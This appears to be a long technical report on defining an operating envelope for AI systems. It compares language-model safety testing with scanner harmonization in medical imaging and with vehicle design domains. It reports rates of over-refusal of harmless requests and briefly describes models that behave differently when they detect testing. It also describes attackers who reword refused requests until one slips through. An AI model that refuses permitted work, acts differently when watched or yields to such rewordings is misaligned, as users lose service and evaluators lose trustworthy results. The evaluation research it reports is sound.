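Gringras gave five models 220 questions both as multiple choice and as open questions, a change that alters the task. Some of the questions measure sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion. GPT-5.2 resisted the user's opinion in 57.1% of multiple-choice answers and 60.0% of open ones. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted it in 42.1% and 75.0%, so which of these two models looks better depends on the format. On general-knowledge questions, all five models did better with multiple choice. A program scored the multiple-choice answers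 and another language model judged the open ones, so some of the difference between formats may come from the scoring. Even so, a developer whose product writes free text should not base its safety case on multiple-choice results.

### Language

Developers do most of their safety training in English, and several teams have tested how well it carries over to other languages. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) took 200 harmful requests in English and produced versions in 60 languages. They also wrote harmless requests with similar wording to measure how often models wrongly refuse. The table gives results for five of the eight models they tested.

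| Model | Complied with harmful requests, original English | Complied, translated versions | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |

Olmo had a perfect record in English but the worst of the five in translation, while Llama did worst in English, so English results alone would have ranked the models in the wrong order. GPT-OSS almost never complied with harmful requests, but it also refused nearly a third of the harmless ones. That figure may be too high, because human raters agreed that the request was harmless in only 65% of the cases they checked. The pairs are also less closely matched than two scans of one slide. The translated versions often replace the harmful phrases with others of the same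 kind, so the differences do not come from language alone.

Zhou and colleagues controlled the content more closely by using the same 190 harmful requests in nine combinations of English, Chinese and Spanish. Mistral Small 4's refusal rate differed by 13.7 percentage points between two combinations involving Spanish, a net change of 26 requests. GPT-5.4-mini's rate differed by less than two points in the matching comparisons. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the study cannot show how many individual refusals would have changed on a rerun.

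The gap is widest in languages with little training text. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that models from several families refused harmful requests at average rates of 87.9% in well-resourced languages, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in the least-resourced. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a joint exercise by government AI safety institutes, found a smaller gap. It tested two older open models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, and found safety results within about 10 to 15% of those in English. The choice of models and languages could explain the disagreement, so neither figure reliably predicts the gap for an untested combination of model and language.

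Quality also falls in some languages. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tested models by having them translate texts through sequences of languages. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 91.0 for quality in well-resourced languages and 75.4 in African and South American ones, where the next-best model scored 43.7. Unnecessary refusals can be just as uneven. In *IndicSafe* (2026), Mistral-7B refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. A language therefore belongs in the envelope only if the system passes tests in that language for harmful requests, harmless requests and answer quality.

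### Long inputs

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four models harmful and harmless tasks that involve calling several tools, and padded the input with up to 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of other text. With random tokens as padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusals of harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, so the extra refusals don't suggest better judgement, and the researchers suspect that something other than safety training triggered them.

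By contrast, Grok 4 Fast refused about 80% of harmful tasks without padding and far fewer at 200,000 tokens. The paper gives the latter rate as about 10% in one place and half the original rate in another. At that length, the model's score on harmless tasks had also fallen to zero, even though its stated context limit was two million tokens. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost only 10 points on harmless tasks, and GPT-5 still refused nearly all the harmful ones.

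For GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, padding did more damage when it came after the task than when it came before. Padding after the task resembles a long document that a user pastes in after stating a task, while padding before it resembles a long conversation that precedes a request.

These figures describe 2025 models on at most 44 distinct tasks. Padding with random tokens is also a harsh test, and ordinary prose did less harm to GPT-4.1-nano. A developer should pad with material like that the system will receive in use, and should not treat a model's advertised input length as the limit of the envelope.

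### The software around the model

In a larger experiment, Gringras compared how six models answered directly and how they answered inside three kinds of agent software. He scored 60,112 answers to questions on social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy and when to refuse.

| Set-up | How it works | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | One call to the model | 75.9% |
| ReAct | The model reasons in steps and can use simple tools | 75.1% |
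| Critic | A second copy of the model reviews the answer | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | Separate calls handle parts of the question, and a final call combines them | 68.6% |

Map-reduce cost 7.3 points, and the cause was partly that it altered the task. Most of the calls that handled parts of a multiple-choice question never received the answer options. When Gringras put the options back, four of five models recovered between 40 and 91% of what they had lost, while Llama 4 recovered nothing. (Claude Opus 4.6 was both a test subject and the main model used to build the test software, but without it the loss is still 5.6 points.)

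The averages hide large differences in both directions. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, leaving the average across models almost unchanged. The critic kept the overall safety score within a point of the original, but it cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions where the passage contains the answer. Accuracy rose slightly on questions where the passage does not contain it. That critic would harm a product that has to find answers in documents.

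Refusals of harmless requests rose from 30.9% when the model answered directly to 32.0% with the critic, a difference that could be chance. Because the effects depend so much on the model and the questions, developers need to test the model inside the software they will deploy, and test again when they replace the model or the software.

### Where the comparison with scanners fails

Unlike a hospital's scanners, the possible wordings of a request can't all be listed, so testers have to sample them. If no answer changes in 1,000 sampled rewordings, the true rate of changes is probably below 0.3%, by the same 3/*n* rule used for slides. But that limit applies only to rewordings produced the same way as the sample. A rate measured on paraphrases written by a language model may be a poor estimate for requests that hurried people type on their phones.

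Some users will also reword a refused request until it gets through. If one rewording in 100 gets a harmful request past the model, the average failure rate across ordinary users may look acceptable. But someone who tries 100 independent rewordings has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and can then share the one that worked. Random sampling measures the average, so it can miss the worst case, which is all an attacker needs. Models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested are even harder to test.

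Changing a test condition can shift a model's responses to deliberately deceptive requests in the opposite direction from its responses to plain ones. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), translating deceptive requests into Bengali raised refusals by 27.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 41.1 for Qwen2.5-7B. When the models did comply, their answers were also less harmful outside English. The researchers concluded that the models were worse at following long role-play set-ups in other languages, and recommended reporting results for the two kinds of request separately. A more capable model might follow the same set-ups well in Bengali and so lose this apparent protection.

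## Correcting shifted inputs instead of excluding them

If a paired test shows that a condition changes a model's outputs too much, the simplest response is to exclude that condition from the envelope. But exclusion also throws away many inputs that the model would have handled well. The alternative is to remove the shift, and developers can do that in three places:

- **The input.** Software can resize an image to a standard pixel size, or adjust its colours to match a reference.
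- **The features.** Developers can correct the numbers that software calculates from the image, such as an embedding.
- **The model.** Further training can teach it to give the same output whichever scanner made the image.

Researchers use the word harmonization for adjusting data from different sources to remove the technical differences between them.

### How ComBat works

The best-known method of harmonization in medical imaging is ComBat. According to *Site effects how-to and when*, researchers first proposed it for measurements of gene activity, and brain-imaging researchers later adopted it. It corrects features, which are numbers calculated from an image, such as the average brightness of a tumour. ComBat treats each measured value *Y* as a sum:

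*Y* = *α* + *Xβ* + *γ* + *δε*

Here *α* is the feature's overall mean. *Xβ* is the effect of known facts about the patient, such as age or diagnosis, which statisticians call covariates. The site, meaning a hospital or a scanner, contributes an offset *γ* and a scale *δ*, which stretches or shrinks the remaining variation *ε*. The aim is to remove *γ* and *δ* and keep everything else. Da-ano, Masson and colleagues (2020), in *Performance comparison of modified ComBat for harmonization of radiomic features*, set out the steps:

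1. Using the data from all sites, estimate *α*, *β* and the feature's standard deviation *σ*. Then standardize each value: *Z* = (*Y* − *α* − *Xβ*)/*σ*.
2. For each site, estimate the offset and scale from the mean and spread of its *Z* values.
3. Adjust these estimates using the site's other features, which gives *γ*\* and *δ*\*.
4. Calculate the corrected value: *Y*\* = (*σ*/*δ*\*)(*Z* − *γ*\*) + *α* + *Xβ*.

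Step 3 is there because a site with few scans gives unreliable estimates. ComBat uses a technique called empirical Bayes, which pulls each feature's estimate towards the average for all features at that site. For the offset, the formula is

*γ*\* = (*nτ*²*g* + *δ*²*m*)/(*nτ*² + *δ*²)

where *n* is the number of scans from the site, *g* is the feature's own estimate, *m* is the average offset across features and *τ*² is the variance of those offsets. Suppose *g* is 0.9, *m* is 0.3, *τ*² is 0.1 and *δ*² is 1. With 10 scans the adjusted offset is 0.6, halfway between the two. With 100 scans it is 0.85, because the feature's own data now count for more.

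Standard ComBat moves every site to a shared average that may match none of them. Da-ano and colleagues warn that this can produce impossible values, such as negative volumes. A variant called M-ComBat adjusts the other sites to match a chosen reference site, which suits a model trained on data from that site. Suppose there are no covariates, the adjustment in step 3 is left out, and a feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 at site A, the reference, and a mean of 13 and a standard deviation of 4 at site B. A value of 17 at B is one standard deviation above B's mean, so it becomes 12, which is one standard deviation above A's.

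### When one site treats sicker patients

That calculation attributes the whole difference between the sites to the equipment. Suppose instead that the scanners are identical, higher values mean worse disease, and B's average is higher because B treats sicker patients. Then the original value of 17 was correct. If the model flags patients above 15, the correction causes it to miss this patient.

Covariates are supposed to keep ComBat from removing real biological differences along with site effects. If researchers include the severity of each patient's illness as a covariate, and both sites treat mild and severe cases, ComBat can estimate the effect of illness separately from that of the site. *TRAECR*, which describes a tool for preparing brain scans for analysis, warns that ComBat may weaken a real biological signal if the relevant factor is unevenly spread across sites and missing from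 the model.

A diagnostic model has a further problem, because nobody knows a new patient's diagnosis yet. A hospital can estimate the offset from past patients with known diagnoses and subtract it from new patients' values. But it cannot correct the scale this way, because the formula stretches or shrinks each value around the average for the patient's diagnosis. If hospital A has only mild cases and hospital B only severe ones, no calculation can separate the effect of the disease from the effect of the scanner. The hospitals would have to scan some of the same patients on both machines.

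Sharma and Tapadiva observed a similar failure with blood cells. They standardized the embeddings from each new dataset using that dataset's own mean and spread. This helped when the five cell types were equally common. In a realistic mix, where most cells are neutrophils, it lowered macro-F1 by 0.07, because the correction treated the abundance of neutrophils as part of the shift.

They got better results by letting the classifier label the cells provisionally and then weighting each labelled type equally in the mean. This improved macro-F1, averaged over the 15 encoders, in all 18 combinations of dataset and cell mix tested. The overall gain was 0.059, about 61% of the gain from using the true labels. The method needs a batch of cells, preferably more than 32, and it depends on provisional labels from a classifier that the shift has already made less accurate.

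### Equal distributions and lost signal

Li, Ammari and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Preprocessing and Harmonization Methods on the Removal of Scanner Effects*, tested ComBat on brain MRI. They scanned six healthy volunteers and artificial objects that imitate brain tissue, each on two scanners with magnetic field strengths of 1.5 and 3 tesla. Each volunteer's two scans were at most 40 minutes apart. They also collected pairs of existing scans from 20 patients with brain tumours, taken 147 days apart on average.

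The team calculated 92 features from matching regions of each pair of images, then measured the share whose distributions differed significantly between scanners. Six methods of adjusting image brightness had little effect on this share, although most made the images themselves more comparable. ComBat reduced the share to nearly zero in every dataset.

That result shows that the two scanners' distributions became similar, but not that the medical information was preserved. Software that replaced every feature with random numbers from a single distribution would also score close to zero. Both machines scanned the same people, so the study could not show what happens when one site has sicker patients. For the tumour patients, the researchers measured only healthy white matter, because the tumours might have changed between scans. They checked that nine materials in one of the artificial objects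 could still be told apart, but a model may depend on much subtler differences.

ComBat can also do worse on ordinary clinical data. Horng, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized ComBat harmonization methods for radiomic features with multi-modal distributions*, applied it to public collections of lung CT scans. In one collection, some features differed between scans made with and without a contrast agent, which makes blood vessels show up. Standard ComBat reduced the share of such features from 54% to 27% with one software package but raised it from 17% to 42% with another. The researchers attribute the poor results to features whose distributions have two peaks, since ComBat assumes a normal distribution.

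A more useful test is whether the corrected features still predict patients' outcomes. Da-ano and colleagues trained models on 119 cervical cancer patients in Brest to predict whether treatment would fail to control the tumour, then tested them on 78 patients from Nantes and Montreal. Every version of ComBat improved the predictions, so the correction must have kept at least some of the relevant signal. In the lung study, standard ComBat made little difference to survival predictions in one collection. The models' c-statistic, the probability of correctly ranking two patients by survival, went from 0.59 to 0.60 with one package and from 0.62 to 0.61 with the other.

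Corrections to the image need the same test. *Harmonization Strategies in Multicenter MRI-Based Radiomics* (Stamoulou, Spanakis and colleagues, 2022) describes a brain tumour study in which resizing images to a common resolution cut the number of features that depended on field strength from 80 to 59 out of 420. Although this made the features more consistent, models built on the resized images still could not separate patients with high and low survival risk. The features may never have contained that information.

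### Removing scanner directions from an embedding

If a change of scanner moves all of a foundation model's embeddings in roughly the same direction, developers can remove that direction from the embeddings. For an embedding *z* and a direction *u* of length 1, the corrected embedding is *z* − (*z*·*u*)*u*. This operation, called projection, also removes any tissue information that lies along *u*.

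Sharma and Tapadiva found the three directions in which their four blood-cell datasets differed most, deleted them and retrained the classifiers. Macro-F1 on the other datasets rose by 0.063 on average, with no loss on the home dataset. The gain was 0.145 for DINOv2-S, a general image model, and about zero for BiomedCLIP. These gains are modest compared with the drops the shift had caused. The deleted directions reflect stain and preparation as well as the scanner.

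A correction also depends on how accurately developers can estimate the direction. Aimoldin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough*, worked out the best possible result for a shift that is the same for every input. With *N* pairs of measurements and *d* numbers in each embedding, deleting the estimated direction leaves about this share of the squared distance between the two sources:

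*d*/(*d* + *Nr*)

Here *r* is the squared size of the shift divided by the variance of the noise in each number. If *r* is 1 and the embedding has 64 numbers, halving the squared distance takes 63 pairs and reducing it to a quarter takes 190. With 2,560 numbers, as in the largest pathology embeddings that Thiringer and colleagues examined, halving it would take about 2,560 pairs. A shift with a larger *r* needs proportionally fewer pairs.

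Detecting a shift takes much less data than removing it. In one example, a statistical test would detect the shift 99.9% of the time, but the best correction that deletes one direction would leave about two thirds of the shift in place. The correction can also look perfect on the pairs used to fit it, because it deletes exactly the average difference between them, including the noise. Developers therefore have to test it on new pairs.

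The new pairs should come from different people. Aimoldin and colleagues applied their formula to sleep recordings from 100 people who wore a clinical device and a headband at the same time. About 70% of the shift between devices remained even after using 128 stretches of recording from one person, whereas adding people kept reducing it. By the same reasoning, a pathology laboratory would learn more from rescanning slides from many patients than from comparing many regions of a few slides.

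Real scanner shifts may be more complicated than a single offset. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) found that the model learned to match tissue across scanners over many layers, and concluded that correcting the final features can reduce the shift but not remove it. They also plotted embeddings of the same tissue from several scanners in two dimensions. The cloud of points kept a similar shape and mostly moved, which suggests that subtracting an offset would fix the problem, but a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of an embedding.

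Their evidence for this is indirect, but Hou and Huang (2026) test it more directly in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*. They compared several corrections on slides scanned by five machines, using two foundation models. Even with paired training scans from all five machines, the best correction reduced the average distance between scans of the same tissue by 48% for one model and 21% for the other.

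### Training a model to ignore the scanner

Carloni and colleagues developed a training method called ScanGen, which inserts a small network between the foundation model and the final classifier. Training rewards the network for placing two scans of the same specimen close together and for keeping different specimens from the same scanner apart. Without the second condition, the network could satisfy the first by giving every specimen the same embedding. The network also learns to predict EGFR mutations in lung cancer, which encourages it to keep the information needed for that task.

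The researchers trained it with 54 specimens scanned on six machines and tested it on 224 others. Variation in scores between scanners fell by 8% to 69%, depending on the foundation model, and AUC rose slightly for all five models. Training with only three types of scanner still reduced the variation across all six by 27%. Including two similar Leica scanners helped less than including more varied ones, so the choice of scanners matters as well as the number.

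ScanGen leaves the foundation model unchanged, and the new network serves only one task. Filiot and colleagues instead retrained ten foundation models. Their average PathoROB robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and most of their scores on other benchmarks also improved. The team released two of the retrained models but, as of September 2026, had not published the training data or procedure, so other developers could not apply the method to their own models.

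*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes SPECTRA, a fine-tuning method from November 2026 with published code and a public dataset. The dataset contains 46 types of human tissue, prepared with 13 staining protocols and scanned on seven machines. For each small image, the model has to find the matching location among 900 images made with a different combination of scanner and stain. All 900 share that combination, so recognising the scanner doesn't help. Training adjusts a set of added weights equal to less than 5% of the model's size.

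The researchers kept two scanners and three stains out of training. When they changed only the scanner, the seven models found the right match among 256 candidates at least 99% of the time, compared with 75–98% before. When they changed only the stain, the rate rose from 56–83% to 88–93%. The training and test images showed the same tissue, so these results show that the models can handle new scanners and stains but don't test them on new patients. On a separate set of 38 classification tasks, average AUC rose for every model.

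SPECTRA also made some results worse. The average calibration error rose for four of the seven models. Accuracy on one set of tumour images from the public TCGA collection fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. In TCGA, the hospital an image came from can indicate the type of cancer, so accuracy may have fallen because the models lost a shortcut that would not work elsewhere. They may equally have lost real biological information, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

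Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026), in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, explain that removing everything that varies between scanners can lower the best accuracy a model can reach, because some of the removed features help with the task. In their tests on outlining organs and tumours in 3D scans, training only on features that are stable across scanners did no better than training on ordinary images with heavy artificial variation. Their method gives the model both the image and the stable features, and hides random parts of this combined input during training so that the model cannot rely on the image alone.

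### What each method needs

| Method | Data needed to set it up | Information needed with each new input |
|---|---|---|
| ComBat | Scans from every site, with site labels and relevant facts about the patients | The site and the same facts about the patient |
| Deleting scanner directions | Embeddings from several known scanners | None |
| ScanGen | The same specimens on several scanners, and correct answers for the task | None |
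| SPECTRA | The same tissue with many scanners and stains | None |
| SLIDERULER, Hou and Huang's method | The same slides on several scanners | Other regions of the same slide |

ComBat can't correct a single input from an unknown source. In the earlier example, a value of 17 is one standard deviation above the mean at site B but 3.5 above it at site A. Without knowing the site, we can't tell whether the value belongs to a fairly typical patient at B or an extreme case at A. Knowing that it came from a new scanner doesn't help either, because one value is not enough to estimate that scanner's offset and scale.

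Da-ano and colleagues tried to work without reliable labels by grouping patients with similar features. On the cervical cancer data, where they knew each patient's hospital, the groups matched the three hospitals for all but one patient. But the method needs many patients, and in other data the groups might reflect the disease instead of the scanner.

Even with correct labels, adding a site can change earlier patients' corrected values. *Comparison of different approaches to manage multi-site magnetic resonance spectroscopy clinical data* points out that ComBat uses the full dataset, so researchers have to repeat the harmonization when they add new data. An earlier value near the cutoff may then cross it. A hospital can avoid this by adjusting every new site to a fixed reference site.

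Hou and Huang designed SLIDERULER to correct a single scan from an unknown machine. It compares up to nine other regions of the slide with similar tissue from a reference scanner, then uses the typical difference to predict how far the machine has shifted the region of interest. On scanners left out of training, the average distance from the reference scan fell by 26% for one foundation model and 16% for the other. But most of the improvement remained when the researchers instead used regions from an unrelated slide on the same scanner, so the slide itself supplied only a small part of the useful information. They did not test whether diagnoses improved.

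The methods that need no extra information will also accept an image from any scanner. They may not work on every scanner, so developers still have to test each scanner type they intend to include.

### Standardizing inputs to a language model

For language models, the equivalent of correcting an image is converting a request into a standard form. Software might put it into labelled fields, extract the text from a scanned letter, translate it into English or use another model to rewrite it in plain wording. Some of these steps can change the meaning more easily than others.

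Moving complete text from one layout to another can be reversible, meaning that software can recover the original exactly and no information is lost. Spelling correction lacks this guarantee because it involves guessing. If a patient asks about Celexa, an antidepressant, and the software changes the name to Celebrex, a painkiller, the model may give a good answer about the wrong drug.

Translation carries a similar risk, as shown by the prompts Zhou and colleagues had to discard. It also tends to be worst in languages with little training text, where it would be most useful.

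Whether translation is worthwhile depends on how many errors it adds. Suppose a model answers 95% of requests correctly in English but only 80% in another language. If translation into English preserves the meaning 90% of the time, and every mistranslated request gets a wrong answer, then 85.5% of the English answers will be correct (0.90 × 0.95), which is better than 80%. But if users need the answers in their own language, and translating back is also right 90% of the time, the figure falls to 77%, which is worse than not translating at all.

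Rewriting can also remove a difference that matters, as ComBat did with the sicker patients. Suppose someone sends a medical advice service a broken, misspelled message about a tight chest. A rewriting model might turn it into "The user reports chest tightness," which keeps the symptom but loses the sign that the person was struggling to type. A tidy summary of a suspicious request might leave out the detail that would have made the model refuse.

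These errors are hard to notice later because the rewritten text is fluent and in the expected format. A check run only on this text may find nothing unusual, even if the original was illegible. The system should therefore keep the original and make it available to later checks.

### Testing the corrector as part of the system

If a system relies on a corrector, the safety case has to cover the corrector and the model together. An error in the corrector can make the model fail on an input it would otherwise have handled well. In the ComBat example, if someone labels an image from site A as coming from site B, a value of 12 that needed no correction becomes 9.5. The safety case therefore needs evidence that the labels are reliable.

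Developers can first run the corrector on inputs that are already in standard form. The outputs should stay the same. Hou and Huang found that their main method moved embeddings even when they came from the reference scanner. A more cautious version reduced this movement by 48 to 84% while keeping 80 to 93% of the improvement on other scanners. For a language model, the equivalent test is to rewrite clear, well-formatted requests and count how many answers change.

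The next step is to repeat the paired test with the corrector in place, on new patients or new requests, and check accuracy and calibration again. In Sharma and Tapadiva's study, the correction that gave each cell type equal weight lowered the calibration error on other datasets only from 0.35 to 0.29. Recalibrating with correct labels from each new dataset lowered it to 0.07, so a hospital may need some diagnosed cases from a new scanner even if the correction itself needs none.

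These results apply only to the versions tested. If developers update the translation model or refit ComBat, they have to run the tests again, because the main model will receive different inputs even if it hasn't changed. If the corrected inputs still miss the limit set in advance, the condition stays outside the envelope.

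## Writing the envelope as a list of checkable conditions

After running paired tests and trying corrections, developers know which conditions matter and which of them the system can handle. They then have to write those conditions down precisely enough that another person or a program can decide whether an input meets them. Automated driving engineers have the most practice at this.

### How driving engineers write an ODD

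An ODD starts from a taxonomy, a list of features of the surroundings that might matter, grouped by type. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), a specification for the British Standards Institution, groups them into scenery such as roads and junctions, environmental conditions such as weather and light, and dynamic elements such as traffic. Many features have a unit. Developers state a rain limit in millimetres per hour, with the period and area used for averaging, because the rain falling on the car can be much heavier than the local average.

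Developers then set a limit for each feature. For a trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, the ODD allowed spaces shared with pedestrians but no public roads, wind of up to 15 metres per second and rain of up to 10 millimetres per hour. Developers can set finer limits with numbers than with named bands. The specification's suggested band for "heavy rain" runs from 7.6 to 50 millimetres per hour, so developers who could only choose whole bands would have had to set the rain limit at 7.6 or 50 millimetres per hour instead of 10.

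Limits can also depend on each other. In one of Khastgir's examples, a vehicle is allowed to drive at 70 miles per hour in dry weather but only 40 in rain. A checklist with one row per feature may have no place for such a rule, so Khastgir also shows how to write an ODD as short sentences with exceptions.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023) drew on the British taxonomy for its standard ISO 34503 and added rules for the format. BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) is a guide to applying the standard. ISO 34503 distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, meaning the conditions where the vehicle will work, and from the current operational domain, meaning the conditions around it at the moment. Developers compare the ODD with the target domain before deployment, and the vehicle's current conditions must stay within the ODD on the road. No ODD will list everything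 that can happen on the road, so ISO asks for objective boundaries and for a fallback, which is what a system does instead of its normal operation when it leaves its limits.

ASAM, an association of car makers, suppliers and research institutes, works on operational design domains (ODDs) that computers can read. Its concept paper compares an imaginary vehicle with an imaginary city. The city may have cyclists, dense traffic, fog and snow, none of which the vehicle can handle, so the vehicle is not allowed to drive itself there. Every situation must count as either inside or outside the ODD. Developers choose whether features they leave out of the definition count as outside ("restrictive" mode) or inside ("permissive" mode). ASAM recommends restrictive mode for the ODD as a whole. ASAM (2025) released the finished standard, OpenODD 1.0.0, in April 2025. It lets developers write an ODD as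 a spreadsheet or as structured text and convert between the two.

Once an ODD is in such a form, software can check conditions against it. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool for this and tries it on a parking assistant. The parking area must be on a curve and longer than 12 metres. The assistant may not operate if the surface has snow or a puddle and the spot is also on the road's shoulder or partly in the car's own lane. The tool rejected a snow-covered, 13-metre area on the shoulder. The rules would allow that area without the snow, or a similar snowy area outside both the shoulder and the lane. A checklist that banned snow and shoulders separately would have excluded both.

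The tool can also find contradictory rules. For example, if one rule required more than 12 metres and another required less than 10, no parking area could satisfy the ODD.

### One envelope for the aircraft, another for the model

In its guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developers describe two sets of conditions. The "operational domain" covers the conditions in which the whole system has to work, and the operational design domain (ODD) covers those for the component that contains the model. The ODD can include features that matter only to the model, such as the contrast of a camera image or the blur from vibration.

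The model's range is sometimes narrower than the system's. Suppose an aircraft may land when visibility is at least 800 metres, but the model that finds the runway in camera images is reliable only above 1,500 metres. At 1,000 metres, the aircraft is within its operational domain but the model is outside its ODD, so the pilots and other instruments have to find the runway without it. Developers occasionally make the model's range wider than the system's because this can improve the model's performance.

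Aviation also uses the ODD to decide what data to collect. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) contrasts this with driving, where developers build ODDs around scenarios. EASA wants experts to check whether the list of parameters is complete and whether the parameters' ranges and dependencies are correct. It gives much less guidance on deriving the model's conditions from the system's, a gap that *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) aims to fill.

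### Khlaaf's taxonomy for general-purpose models

A language model needs a different taxonomy because categories such as rain and road type don't apply to it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), which reappeared as a preprint in 2026, proposed one for AI in general, with five categories. The table also sorts them by how much of each category could be checked by software on every input, which matters for enforcement.

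| Category | Examples | What software can check | What an assessor has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | Finance, health, law | The topic of a request, with some errors | Whether the system should serve this domain at all |
| Users and agents | End users, people whose data the system uses, human reviewers | Who has logged in, and with what role | Who else could be harmed; whether reviewers can really intervene |
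| Vector, the part of the system where a hazard can arise | Sensors, training data, source code, interfaces | The type of input and the interface it came through | Faults in the training data or the code |
| Protected characteristics | Age, race, disability, language | Language; age, if it is on record | Whether the system works as well for one group as for another |
| Assets | Money, data, computing power | Access rights and amounts | How much loss is acceptable |

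Khlaaf argues that general-purpose models are hard to assess because nobody has said what they are for, which leaves too many possible uses and therefore too many possible risks. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by approving a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and they have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf likewise sees no need to evaluate a general model on every conceivable task first, and recommends a separate risk assessment for each intended use because the same hazard can have different causes and consequences in different domains.

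The comparison with aircraft supports testing the finished product, but testing the general model is useful too. Aviation authorities certify engines separately, then examine the aircraft with the engine installed. A general-purpose model is more like the engine than the aircraft. A bank and a hospital can both use a developer's results on how often the model follows harmful instructions, but each still has to test its own system. Some dangers also have little to do with the declared use, such as the theft of a model that could help someone build a weapon.

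For each use, Khlaaf's assessors go through all the categories and record how each could contribute to harm. One sample entry describes a skin-cancer classifier that may miss cancers on non-white skin because its training data represent some groups poorly. The entry lists health as the domain, training data as the vector and race as the protected characteristic. Assessors then rate the hazard's severity and probability, choose measures to reduce the risk, and rate the hazard again. Khlaaf doesn't specify how to estimate the probability. This is a large gap because assessors can't tell from a model's design how often it will fail.

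The taxonomy works well for finding hazards, but it does not yet define an envelope, because "finance" has no limit that an input could exceed. Protected characteristics are particularly unsuitable as a check on each input. Software that guessed customers' race from their messages would often be wrong, and would be objectionable even when right. Excluding patients with darker skin from the cancer classifier's envelope might make the safety case sound, but those patients would lose the service. Protected characteristics belong mainly in the tests before release, where a poor result for one group is a reason to improve the model.

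A hazard becomes part of the envelope when someone turns it into a condition with a limit. If an agent might pay the wrong person, one condition could be that the customer has logged in, and another that no payment exceeds a fixed sum.

### Declared limits in law

Medical device regulators already approve devices for a stated use. In the United States, a manufacturer must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a device's indications for use, which include the disease and patients it is for. For software that helps pathologists examine slide images, FDA rules also require the label to name the specimen type, intended users and necessary equipment, such as scanners. The FDA authorized the first such product, Paige Prostate, in 2021. Its indications cover prostate needle biopsies and name one scanner, the Philips Ultra Fast Scanner.

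These limits mainly restrict what the manufacturer may claim. Doctors can generally use a legally sold device outside them, and the label does not stop anyone from loading an image from another scanner. A hospital that wants to enforce the limits has to use its own software or procedures.

The European Union's AI Act relies on a system's "intended purpose", which is the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as set out in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. An advertisement can therefore widen the purpose beyond the limits in the manual. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, providers must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. A warning in the instructions is not enough if the provider knows that users will ignore it. Organizations that use these systems must follow the instructions.

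EASA is working out in detail what such requirements mean for aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a three-month consultation, the first of two stages, began that November.

General-purpose models don't fit this scheme because they have no single purpose, so the Act gives their developers separate duties. These developers generally have to document the tasks they intend the model to perform and the kinds of system it can go into. They also have to tell companies that build on the model what input formats it accepts and how long an input can be. Developers of the most capable models must also assess large-scale risks, whatever the model's use.

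Whoever turns the model into a product then sets its intended purpose. Suppose a bank uses a general-purpose chatbot that was not sold for high-risk uses to judge whether customers are creditworthy, which the Act lists as high-risk. The bank has changed the system's purpose, so it takes on the duties of a provider. Answering questions about account fees is not on that list, so the bank's declared envelope can affect which legal duties apply as well as what it has to test.

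### An envelope for a bank's support agent

In this example, a bank builds a customer-service agent on a general-purpose language model. The agent reads customers' accounts, explains what it finds and refunds fees that the bank charged by mistake. The table gives the agent's envelope for one fixed version of the model, system prompt and surrounding software. The bank and all the limits are invented.

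| Condition | Limit | How the bank checks it | Evidence for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Adults who have logged in to their own personal account | Login; age and account type in the bank's records | Tests on requests from a random sample of these customers |
| Tasks | Explain a transaction, explain a fee, or refund a fee charged by mistake | A classifier labels each request; the refund tool accepts only fees | Accuracy on each task, and on similar requests that the agent should turn down |
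| Languages | English and Spanish, one language per message | Language-identification software | Paired tests in both languages with harmful requests, harmless requests and ordinary questions |
| Input types | Text of up to 2,000 characters per message; no audio, images or attachments | The chat window accepts nothing else | Tests on misspelled, dictated and pasted messages |
| Context length | 20,000 tokens, counting instructions, conversation and account data | Software counts the tokens before every call to the model | Tests at several lengths up to 20,000, padded with real account histories |
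| Tools | Read transactions, search the fee rules, issue a refund | Software blocks every other call | Tests with each tool working, failing and returning no data |
| Permissions | Read only this customer's account; refund up to €50 per conversation, and only to the account that paid the fee | The bank's servers enforce these limits, whatever the model requests | Attempts to reach other accounts or exceed the sum; a calculation of possible losses |
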